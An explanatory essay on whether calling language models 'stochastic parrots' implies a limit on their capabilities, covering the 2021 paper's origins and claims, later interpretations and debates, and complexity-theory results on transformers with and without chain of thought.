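# Does calling language models stochastic parrots imply a limit on what they can do?

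## Where the phrase comes from and which systems it described

"Stochastic parrot" is a term for a language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) used it for programs that produce fluent text by combining pieces of language according to probability, with no reference to what the text means. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team when they wrote the paper. The phrase spread well beyond research. The American Dialect Society chose it as the AI-related word of the year for 2023, and the paper has over 8,000 citations, according to *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025).

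Many people now take the phrase to mean that there are tasks language models will never manage, however large they grow. Whether it does mean that depends partly on which programs the paper described, and those programs differed a good deal from the ones in use in late 2026.

### How a language model predicts text

A language model processes text split into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation (*Talking About Large Language Models*, 2022). Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one and are together called the probability distribution over the next token. To write, the software usually draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. "Stochastic" refers to this random draw, which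 is also why the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can lead to different answers.

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system trained to estimate how likely a token is, given the text before it or, in some models, the text on both sides. They trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949 and the first working versions to the early 1980s. The definition therefore covers programs of very different power.

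One unfinished sentence shows the difference: "The keys that I left on the kitchen table". An n-gram model, the older sort, works from counts of short word sequences and looks only at the last few words, usually five or fewer. With a window of two words, it estimates the probability of a candidate word *w* like this:

P(*w* | kitchen table) = count("kitchen table *w*") / count("kitchen table")

Suppose that "kitchen table" occurs 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "is" 40 times and by "are" twice. The model gives "is" a probability of 0.04 and "are" a probability of 0.002, so the singular verb is twenty times as likely. A window of five words ("left on the kitchen table") barely helps, because "keys" still falls outside it and the longer sequence may be so rare that there is almost nothing to count.

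A transformer, the design behind today's large models, can use the whole sentence and a lot of text before it. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, using weights that the model computes from the text. Information from "keys" can therefore reach the point after "table", and a well-trained transformer gives "are" the much higher probability. The model's predictions come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than from a table of counts. The same parameters produce predictions for sentences that do not appear in the training text.

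### What the models of 2020 had, and what came later

Bender and colleagues list twelve models from 2019 to 2021. The first, Google's BERT, has 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. The last, Google's Switch-C, has 1.57 trillion parameters, roughly 4,600 times as many, and was trained on 745 gigabytes, roughly 47 times as much. BERT fills gaps in existing text, while GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that made machine writing famous, continues a text from left to right.

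All of them went through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. For a model like GPT-3, the software gives the model a passage and gets back a probability for each possible next token. It then computes a penalty equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty and repeats the process over hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

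When OpenAI first released GPT-3, it had little beyond this. It could still take on tasks it hadn't been trained for if the prompt contained an instruction and a few examples. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained this "in-context learning" in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. She compared fine-tuning (further training on one task) to cramming for a single exam, and in-context learning to sitting an exam after looking at the instructions and some sample questions. When she tried the model on a language she had made up, it picked out the rule. She was unsure whether to call that generalising or combining things the model had already encountered, and doubted that the two are easy to distinguish.

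Since then developers have added several things to pre-training.

Post-training is later training on instructions paired with good answers, on human ratings, or on answers that software can check. A model that has only been pre-trained may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes an answer the likely continuation.

Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model makes several attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a checker marks them. Training then raises the probability of the attempts that earned a reward. The model is trained to meet the checker's standard, and the text that meets it need not be anything a person ever wrote.

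Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so this text can serve as working memory.

For images and sound, another component turns patches of a picture or slices of a recording into lists of numbers, which the transformer processes alongside those for text. Tool use depends on software around the model. When the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as a search query or a piece of code, that software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Most people now use a deployed system, which consists of the model together with its instructions, tools and memory.

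| | GPT-3 in 2020 | Leading models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on text prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training | Not in the first release; fine-tuning for single tasks existed | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Only in separate experiments | Yes, with human ratings and with checked answers |
| Chain of thought | Only if the prompt drew it out | Yes, after training for it |
| Image and audio input | No | Images as a rule, audio in some |
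| Tool use | No | Yes, including search and running code |

### How the phrase arose

The argument behind the phrase predates it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in July 2020, Bender and Koller objected to papers and press reports that credited models such as BERT with "understanding" language. They separated form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, from meaning, which they defined as the relation between form and a communicative intent about something outside language. They argued that a system that learns from form alone has no way to learn meaning, and illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable.

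Several writers used the parrot comparison that year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "randomized parrots" in an email. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann and colleagues, the philosopher Regina Rini imagined people trading brief messages online without bothering to check whether the other was human or a "statistical parrot". Justin Khoo, another contributor, came even closer to the later wording. He wrote that bots speak only as parrots do, stringing together symbols that form words and phrases without intending to communicate anything.

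Bender and Gebru wrote the 2021 paper in September and October 2020 with Angelina McMillan-Major, also of the University of Washington, and Gebru's Google colleague Margaret Mitchell, who is listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced Gebru out on 2 December 2020 after a long disagreement over the paper's release, though the company's leadership maintained that she had resigned, according to The Swaddle. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. The company said it fired her because she had moved electronic files outside the company, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

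Bender and colleagues define "stochastic parrot" at the end of a passage about how people interpret language. They argue that people who hear or read language build a partial picture of whoever produced it, even someone they have never met. This picture includes what that person believes and intends, and what the two of them both take for granted. People do the same with machine text, and so they find coherence in words that nobody meant. To counter that impression, the paper describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data, using probabilistic information about how they combine but not their meaning. Bender has since said that the metaphor is better understood through the verb "to parrot", to repeat without understanding, than through the bird, and that "stochastic" allows for output that does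 not copy the training text word for word.

The passage was ahead of its time in describing models that write for readers. Bender recalls in the 2025 interview that most language models in late 2020 did not do this, and that she and her co-authors thought they were taking a risk. A typical model was part of a speech recogniser. Other parts of the system proposed several transcriptions of a recording, and the model ranked them by how much they resembled its training text, so the content still came from the speaker. Near the end of the 2021 paper, Bender and her co-authors separate the two uses, asking how to limit the harms of models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping the same models for speech recognition. Here the phrase refers to one use of language models, producing text for people to read, whereas the defining sentence applies it to language models in general.

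The two papers also define "language model" slightly differently, which matters more now than it did then. Bender and Koller reserve the term for a system trained *only* on predicting strings, while the 2021 definition drops the "only". A leading model of late 2026 falls outside the first definition because its training also includes reinforcement learning on checked answers. It still fits the second because prediction remains the first stage of its training. Anyone who carries over an argument from 2020 has to say which definition it depends on.

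### What else the 2021 paper covers

The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and most of its ten pages of main text deal with that question. The words "stochastic parrot" appear twice in those pages, not counting the title and headings.

Bender and colleagues first discuss the emissions and expense of training language models. They cite an estimate that training one transformer, together with an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. The same source estimated that improving a model's score by 0.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, took about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues ask who bears the consequences, and point out that people in the Maldives, who are likely to lose their land to the sea, get no comparable models in their own language, Dhivehi.

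The paper also argues that a very large collection of web text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's users in the United States were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow the sample further. One widely used collection drops every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, which also removes text from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. Models trained on the remaining text pick up its biases. The paper recommends that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document.

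The third subject is research effort. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" sampled papers from three leading conferences since 2018 and found that about 26% cited the BERT paper. Much of the field was busy beating tests of language understanding with ever larger models. The paper argues that models pass these tests without understanding anything, and it cites experiments that exposed this by removing accidental cues from the test data. It objects that this research took effort away from work on systems that do capture meaning and on smaller, better-documented datasets.

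The paper only then introduces the phrase "stochastic parrot" and discusses the harms of fluent text for which nobody is accountable. These include the spread of stereotypes, easily produced recruitment material for extremists, and mistranslations so fluent that readers don't suspect an error. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper closes with recommendations on planning and on consulting the people a system may affect.

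The phrase "stochastic parrot" began as one step in an argument about cost, data and misplaced trust. Later readers also took it as a prediction about what language models can do, but the description alone does not settle which prediction to make. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, David Chalmers called the model's training mindless because it only analyses the statistics of language. Yet he thought that doing this really well requires some capacities of general intelligence, and he saw glimmers of them in GPT-3. People who think the phrase implies a limit start from much the same account of the training and expect the opposite. The question is whether the description implies anything about what these systems can do.

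## What the authors claim and what others mean by the phrase

In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Emily Bender writes that "stochastic parrot" describes language models. She doesn't offer the phrase as an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and she says it doesn't place the models on a scale of progress. Someone who accepts this account can call a model a stochastic parrot without predicting what its successors will fail to do.

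Several of Bender's other statements fit this. A month before the 2021 paper appeared, she told Tech Brew (2021) that she and her co-authors wanted to collect the risks of ever-bigger models in one place, because developers were rushing ahead without thinking much about those risks. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she asked whether people judge any other technology by an imagined future. Bender and Inie (2026) wrote in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence would not make a system intelligent. On that view, a machine's lack of intelligence doesn't by itself imply that it will do the task badly.

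In other remarks, she does address what the systems can do. She holds that "AI" is not a feasible goal and that generating text is a poor approximation of most computing tasks.

Bender's remark about feasibility could mean either that nobody has defined a goal to reach or that no computer can be intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The researchers who coined it for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender describes this as an unfounded assumption that learning and intelligence are computable. If she means that nobody has defined a goal, her remark implies no limit on any particular task, and the same article lists programs that calculate the likely shape of a protein or a good move in Go. If she means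 that no computer can be intelligent, the limit applies only to tasks that need intelligence in her sense, and her remark about flawless performance makes it hard to name one.

Bender's remark about computing tasks is more concrete. A spreadsheet adds up a column of figures by following the rules of arithmetic, while a language model on its own writes a likely-looking total. Bender says that text generation does most such tasks poorly, which allows that it may do some well and may improve at the rest. The remark applies less clearly to a deployed system that writes a short program, runs it and reports the result, because the program does the sum.

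Bender makes broader statements in interviews. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she describes the effort that goes into selling something that clearly cannot work as its sellers say. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she calls it fiction that companies have built, or are about to build, all-powerful machines. How much of a limit these statements imply depends on what the sellers promise, since a machine could fall well short of being all-powerful and still do most office work.

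### What the 2021 paper says about ability

Bender and colleagues appear to state a limit in the introduction to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", where they write that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". They don't say which tasks can't be approached this way, so the sentence would still be true if manipulating form turned out to be enough for writing software or proving theorems.

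"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses its strongest wording in section 5, on tests of language understanding. It says that "no actual language understanding" takes place when models do these tests, and supports this in two ways.

One set of experiments removed accidental cues from the test data. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the answer containing the word "not" is correct 70 times. A model that always picks that answer scores 70%. Researchers then add a mirrored copy of every question, worded so that the other answer becomes correct. The model would then get 70 of the original questions and 30 of the copies right, or 100 out of 200, which is no better than guessing. Such a result shows a lack of ability, but only for one model on one test. A later model might answer both versions correctly.

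The other support is Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form has no access to meaning. This argument doesn't depend on test results, so even a perfect score by a later model wouldn't refute it. Bender and colleagues conclude from it that claims about what models can do "must be carefully characterized", not that the models will fail.

The section goes on to Karen Spärck Jones, a computer scientist who had argued that anyone using a language model for a task takes on one of three commitments. They may treat the task as recovering a message from a noisy signal, which makes sense for speech recognition but rarely elsewhere. They may give up on theoretical insight and treat the model as "just some convenient technology". Or they may assume, usually without noticing, that

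I(input; meaning | output) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. According to the equation, the input adds no information about the meaning once you have the output. This is false for a summary of a contract, because the contract contains information that the summary leaves out. All of this is a complaint about theory, and a technology that an engineer finds convenient may still work very well.

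The authors end the section by asking whether the field learns anything about machine understanding if a large model can manipulate form well enough to "cheat its way through" tests meant to require understanding. The question makes sense only if a system without understanding can score highly. The authors also say that models had already "bulldozed" existing tests. High scores were therefore compatible with the "stochastic parrot" description from the start.

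Just before defining the phrase in Section 6, Bender and colleagues say that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. In a footnote, they say that steering a model towards a style or topic doesn't give it communicative intent, and that one way to see the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A company could accept that responsibility by contract without changing the model's parameters. The claim about a model of the world is easier to test, because researchers can look inside a language model for something that tracks, say, the positions of pieces in a chess game.

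In the paper's main example of machine text, GPT-3 successfully wrote a long, detailed biography of the leader of the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, from a prompt of questions and answers about the group. The authors call the text coherent and on topic, but say the coherence is only apparent because readers supply it. Their objection would apply even if the biography had no errors.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" forecasts a limit outright only once, in a footnote near the end, which says that automatic captioning "likely may never be good enough" to replace captions written by people. But captioning is a form of speech recognition, not a use of a model as a stochastic parrot, and the authors don't derive the forecast from the phrase.

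### Two narrower versions

In *🎯🦜* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, goes through the definition of a stochastic parrot and the sentences before it one by one. He says he may not understand what one is supposed to be. His own version is a system that writes fluently, has no informed intention and operates without accountability.

He accepts that models lack communicative intent, because they have no message of their own to convey. His example for models of the world is a chatbot that can look up whether a train has left the station. He says the lookup may make the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model receives the train's status as more text. So in his view, a system can gain an ability and still fit the description.

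Salvaggio has more trouble with two other statements. Bender and colleagues say that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio points out that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with others, but he defends the claim on the grounds that the data contains their words and not the intent behind them. He finds it hardest to accept the claim that there is no model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader, partly by training them on human ratings. That training came into wide use after the paper, so this part of the description may fit current models less well than it fitted GPT-3.

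Margaret Mitchell, another of the four authors, published a post in March 2026 called *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. People who have discussed it report that she says the phrase applies to language models but not to whole AI systems. A limit on language models may therefore not limit the products that use them. If a language model couldn't multiply large numbers reliably, a product that passes the numbers to a calculator still could, and on Mitchell's distinction that product isn't a stochastic parrot.

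### What other people mean

Outside the paper, people often add "just" or "merely" to the phrase. Predictive Analytics World quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that some people believe the models understand and others believe they are "just stochastic parrots". The Computer History Museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* uses "merely". Both words rank the models below something better, which Bender says the phrase itself doesn't do. *Media*, Bender's list of her press appearances, includes a 2025 headline from the broadcaster RTS that calls AI a stochastic parrot and adds that it has no capacity for reasoning.

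Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, applied the phrase to people too. Tyson recalls in *LLM?* that Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". If that were true, being a stochastic parrot would not prevent a language model from doing anything a person can do.

A taxonomy posted on a discussion forum in 2026 distinguishes seven claims that people make with the phrase. A commenter added an eighth about grounding, which is a link between words and something other than text. The claims lead to quite different predictions.

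| Claim about the model | What people mean by it | Does it predict failure at tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a Markov chain | It only reproduces how often symbols follow one another in the training text | Yes |
| It doesn't reason | It lacks inner operations such as reflection, even if its answers look the same | Only if some tasks need those operations |
| Its skill is an artefact of training | What looks like reasoning is a surface pattern that breaks down on unfamiliar problems | Yes |
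| Its knowledge is frozen | Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it can't revise its beliefs | Yes, where a task needs lasting learning and nothing else supplies it |
| It has no social standing | Nobody can hold it to what it says | No |
| It has no goals | It pursues no ends of its own | Only if some tasks need such ends |
| It has no consciousness or soul | It lacks something beyond computation | No |
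| It has no grounding | Its words have no link to anything outside text | Only if some tasks need that link |

The Markov claim describes the n-gram models of the previous section well. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state, which for an n-gram model is the last few words. A transformer that reads a fixed amount of text is technically a Markov chain too, but its state is all of that text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and room for 2,048 of them, it has 50,000^2,048 possible states, a number with more than 9,600 digits. No training text could contain more than a tiny fraction of these states, so the model has to compute its predictions for the rest, and we can't tell how well it can do so from the fact that it is a Markov chain. The 2021 paper doesn't make the mistake of equating transformers with n-gram models, since it discusses how much more text transformers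 can take into account.

People who call the models' skill an artefact make the clearest prediction. They expect a model to do well on problems that resemble its training data and to fail when those problems are changed, which anyone can test.

The claim that models don't reason is less precise. Some people define reasoning by the internal process, so by their definition a model could answer every question correctly and still not reason. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, argues that reliable generalisation to new cases requires explicit operations on symbols, such as applying a rule to a variable. If he is right, a neural network without such operations should fail in observable ways. This prediction follows from his premise about symbols and doesn't depend on calling models parrots.

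The claim about frozen knowledge was only partly true even of GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. It lost what it had picked up once those examples were removed. Whether this stops a deployed system from doing a job depends on whether its software can store notes and add them to later prompts.

People who say that a model has no social standing mean that it can't take responsibility for a statement or owe anyone a reason. Even a program that reasoned perfectly would lack standing as long as nobody held it to account. This view is close to Salvaggio's and to the footnote on accountability in the 2021 paper.

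The commenter had good reason to add grounding, because it is central to the argument about form and meaning that Bender and Koller made in 2020. *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding*, a post on a university blog, says that Bender's distinction between form and meaning is really about the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be about things. It still has to be shown that a task can't be done without that link between symbols and things.

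### Do critics move between versions?

The taxonomy's author says critics who have lost the argument on one version of the claim can move to another without admitting it, because nobody ever defined the phrase precisely.

Student Life quotes Bender as saying in a 2024 lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that people might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She might mean that nothing in the process aims at truth, so a correct answer is a by-product of producing likely text. That could be true even of a model that is right 99% of the time. Or she might mean that the answers are no more reliable than random ones. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random answers get about 25 right, and models that score far above that on fresh questions disprove the claim. The 2021 paper's account of models bulldozing tests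 also counts against it, since random answers wouldn't do well on those tests. The way models produce text supports only the first reading, but the comparison with a toy suggests the second.

Bender and Inie similarly say in their article that flawless performance wouldn't make a system intelligent, and soon afterwards that human-sounding language oversells a system that is "likely to under-deliver". These views are consistent, but the claim about under-delivering needs evidence of how the systems perform, which the claim about intelligence doesn't provide.

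The accusation is partly right. Bender makes claims about reliability alongside a description that doesn't imply them, and listeners can easily take one as support for the other. There is also some evidence that she has retreated. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that a model trained only on form would fail at particular tasks, including simple arithmetic, whereas Bender now says that the phrase isn't a hypothesis. But the phrase comes from a different paper, published in 2021, which already allowed for high scores without understanding, so she didn't need to invent that position after the models improved.

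The accusation is weakest when it is made against all critics as if they held one view. Marcus expects failures because of what he thinks reasoning requires, while Salvaggio mainly cares about intention and accountability. They would still disagree if a new model did well on every test.

### The debate between Bender and Bubeck

On 25 March 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck was the lead author of the widely discussed 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The moderator, Eliza Strickland of the magazine IEEE Spectrum, asked whether language models really understand, or just mimic their training data. The museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises the debate.

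Bender took the question to be about what the models have access to. She said that people talking to each other use context and cues from the speaker, while the models learn only from the form of words. A chatbot's output makes sense, she said, only because its users interpret it. She called understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, including access to data that companies keep hidden. In her view, a model's responses to prompts may look like reasoning, but they test only how closely the system models its training data.

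Bubeck mostly talked about what people can do with the models. He described the models' progress from high-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. He suggested that people ask whether a chatbot has helped *them* understand something, rather than whether the chatbot understood it. He also said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder", which he took as a reason to try the system. Bender and her co-authors had said nearly the same about coherence in 2021, as a warning that readers see things in machine text that aren't there.

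Neither Bubeck nor Bender thought a high score on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, would settle the question they were debating. Bubeck said that benchmarks don't show understanding, and that people can judge it only by questioning a system in depth. Bender said that any benchmark is a small selection from a "whole wide world". She also pointed out that licensing and academic exams are meant to measure people's understanding, and Bubeck agreed to some extent.

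Bubeck and Bender also disagreed about where the technology is heading and whether to use it. Bubeck thought artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a machine that matches people across most mental work, was plausible. Bender objected to the assumption that it is coming. In her closing remarks she urged schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, calling it worse than nothing, while Bubeck advised people to see for themselves whether the tools are useful. These two pieces of advice do conflict. To choose between them, a hospital would need to know how often the system makes mistakes and how serious the consequences are. Knowing whether the system understands language would not give the hospital that information.

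## What would count as a limit on capability

A hospital can find out how often a particular chatbot makes mistakes by testing it. People who say that language models have a limit are claiming more, namely that every future model of the same kind will fail too. To make such a claim, which amounts to a capability ceiling, they have to specify a kind of system *S*, a class of tasks *T* and a success criterion *C*. The claim is then:

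No system in *S* meets *C* on *T*, however much anyone increases its scale or data or changes its training.

For example, *S* might be transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps, *T* the multiplication of two 20-digit numbers, and *C* a correct answer at least 99 times in 100. One system in *S* that meets *C* refutes the claim. Failures alone can't prove it, because a larger or better-trained system might succeed. Anyone who claims a limit therefore needs an argument that covers every system in *S*, including those nobody has built yet.

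### Weaker claims that sound similar

If today's best model gets only 60 of 100 multiplications right, that is a present failure of one model, and the next may or may not do better.

Unreliability is different again, because an unreliable system can do the task but doesn't always succeed. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 single-digit products. Leaving aside the additions, a model that writes these out and gets one in 1,000 wrong completes about 67% of the multiplications without a mistake. A model using the same method that gets only one in 10,000 wrong completes about 96% without a mistake.

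In this example, whether a system counts as limited also depends heavily on the criterion. Suppose *C* demands 99% accuracy for numbers of every length. Any system that makes errors at a fixed rate per step will then fail on long enough numbers, because they take more steps. A person with pencil and paper would fail too, so this limit is not specific to machines.

Slowing progress is easy to mistake for a ceiling. Imagine two kinds of model that both start with errors on 20% of problems. In the first kind, each doubling in size removes 10% of the errors. In the second, errors on 5% of problems remain at any size, and each doubling removes 15% of the other errors. After five doublings the error rates are 11.8% and 11.7%, so it would be hard to tell the two kinds apart from test results. After 29 doublings they are 0.9% and 5.1%, which puts the first kind above 99% accuracy, a level the second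 can never reach because its ceiling is 95%.

The first kind would still be useless in practice, because 29 doublings make a model more than 500 million times as large, and that would cost too much. A buyer may not care whether the obstacle is cost or a ceiling, but a cheaper method can remove only the obstacle of cost, and more spending can't get a system past a ceiling.

Lack of understanding concerns what goes on inside a system. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) accepts that a model might score highly on a test without understanding anything.

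### One task, three systems

Whether a ceiling exists also depends on where *S* begins and ends. Multiplication shows this well.

A text-only pre-trained model that answers a multiplication problem immediately has to start with the first digit of the product. That digit can depend on the last digit of the input. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002. The model has to work out all the carrying in its layers before it writes anything.

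A post-trained model can write out the partial products of a multiplication and then add them, so it no longer has to do everything at once. Its main problem is then how often it makes small mistakes.

A deployed system with a calculator only has to copy the two numbers into a request and the result into its answer. It can still miscopy a digit or fail to use the calculator, but the length of the multiplication hardly matters any more.

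In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) argues that people who call these systems "just autocomplete" or "stochastic parrots" often miss the difference between a model and a deployed system. He says they use a fact about training as an account of everything a deployed system can do. He recommends that anyone describing a capability state which tools and surrounding software the system had and how it picked its tokens.

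The calculator did the multiplying, which matters to a researcher who wants to know what a model can learn from text, but much less to a firm that wants its accounts done. Either can choose the *S* that suits their question, but they have to choose it before they see the result. Otherwise, a critic can defend any limit by excluding every component that helps, and an enthusiast can overcome it by adding components, even a human expert on the phone.

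### A limit with a proof

Computer scientists have proved limits of this kind for transformers. The best-known result, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), covers transformers that have a fixed number of layers and answer in one pass, without using any of their own output as input. It also assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n* (log₂ *n* is 11 for 2,048 tokens and about 20 for a million).

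Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class called TC0, which contains the problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. These circuits are made of AND, OR, NOT and "majority" gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. The depth, meaning the longest chain of gates from input to output, has to stay the same however long the input gets.

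The proof converts the transformer into a circuit. Within a layer, attention mostly takes weighted averages over the input, and majority gates can average *n* numbers in a fixed number of steps. The rest of the layer does a small calculation at every position in parallel. Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a stack of a fixed number of layers. This holds for every setting of the parameters, so the training text and training method make no difference.

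*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that multiplication is in TC0. It also shows that one-pass transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if the list of numbers representing each token can grow with the input. So a theorem limiting one-pass transformers to TC0 would not explain why a model fails at long multiplication in one pass.

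A task that probably lies outside TC0 is keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them. Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and the instructions are:

1. Swap the first two cups, which gives B A C D E.
2. Move the last cup to the front, which gives E B A C D.
3. Swap the third and fifth cups, which gives E B D C A.

This is easy with three instructions. Working through a list of *n* instructions one at a time takes *n* steps. A faster method combines neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions and 20 for about a million. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but the model's number of layers is fixed.

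NC1 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with this slowly growing depth and gates with at most two inputs. David Barrington showed in 1986 that any problem in NC1 can be turned into finding the combined effect of a list of rearrangements of five objects. If a one-pass transformer could do this for lists of every length, TC0 would contain all of NC1, and most specialists believe it doesn't. Rearrangements of four objects don't pose this difficulty because they form a solvable group, and TC0 circuits can handle any solvable group, according to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025).

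The ceiling is that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, answering in one pass (*S*), can't track five objects (*T*) and give correct answers for lists of every length (*C*). More data wouldn't help, and neither would using more numbers to represent each token. Extra layers would only make the failure start at longer lists.

Even this result depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which nobody has proved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, it isn't even known whether TC0 is smaller than P, the apparently much larger class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The theorem also applies only to inputs that are long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal don't give a length at which real models should start to fail. Li and colleagues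 add that the proof assumes the model rounds a sum only at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. For some common number formats, it isn't known whether the bound still holds when rounding is done that way. However, *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

Li and colleagues show that a related limit holds without any unproved assumption. If the precision stays fixed while the input grows, a one-pass transformer can't even solve every problem in TC0. For example, it can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even in long enough strings of 0s and 1s.

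### What happens when the model writes things down

The obstacle disappears if the model is allowed to write out the order of the cups after every instruction. To write each new line, it needs only the previous line and one new instruction. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible rearrangements, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every step, however long the list is. The model does the steps one at a time in its output because it has too few layers to do them all internally. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* notes that a transformer with one or two layers is enough.

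Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on lists of five-object rearrangements. Models that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Models that wrote out the intermediate results did well. To check whether the intermediate results had helped only by giving these models more to learn from, the researchers trained other models to predict the same results without letting them read their own output. These models didn't master the task either, so the advantage came from using the written steps.

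In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more a transformer can compute when it writes more steps before answering.

| Number of steps | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | At most, problems that need only a very small working memory |
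| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including tracking the five cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000 for *n*² | Exactly the problems in P |

For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including what it changed on the tape and which way it moved. To find out what a square currently contains, the transformer looks up the most recent change to that square. It therefore needs one token for each step of the machine, plus a few to write the answer. Writing only a logarithmic number of tokens before the answer helps much less, and they knew of no concrete problem where it would help at all.

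Merrill and Sabharwal already said in their 2022 paper that a model that reads its own previous output falls outside the original theorem's assumptions. Anyone who cites the theorem as a limit on current chatbots, which write long chains of thought, has changed *S*.

The positive results show only that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealised transformer, not that training will find them. Long computations can also be impractical, since a million steps means running a large model a million times.

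In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which problems a transformer can learn to solve by chain of thought when the inputs are longer than any in its training. One of the senior authors is Alexander Koller, who wrote the 2020 paper on form and meaning with Bender. The team found that a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions can again learn to solve only problems in TC0 this way, at least under an idealised account of learning. If the vocabulary may grow with the size of the problem, the restriction goes away.

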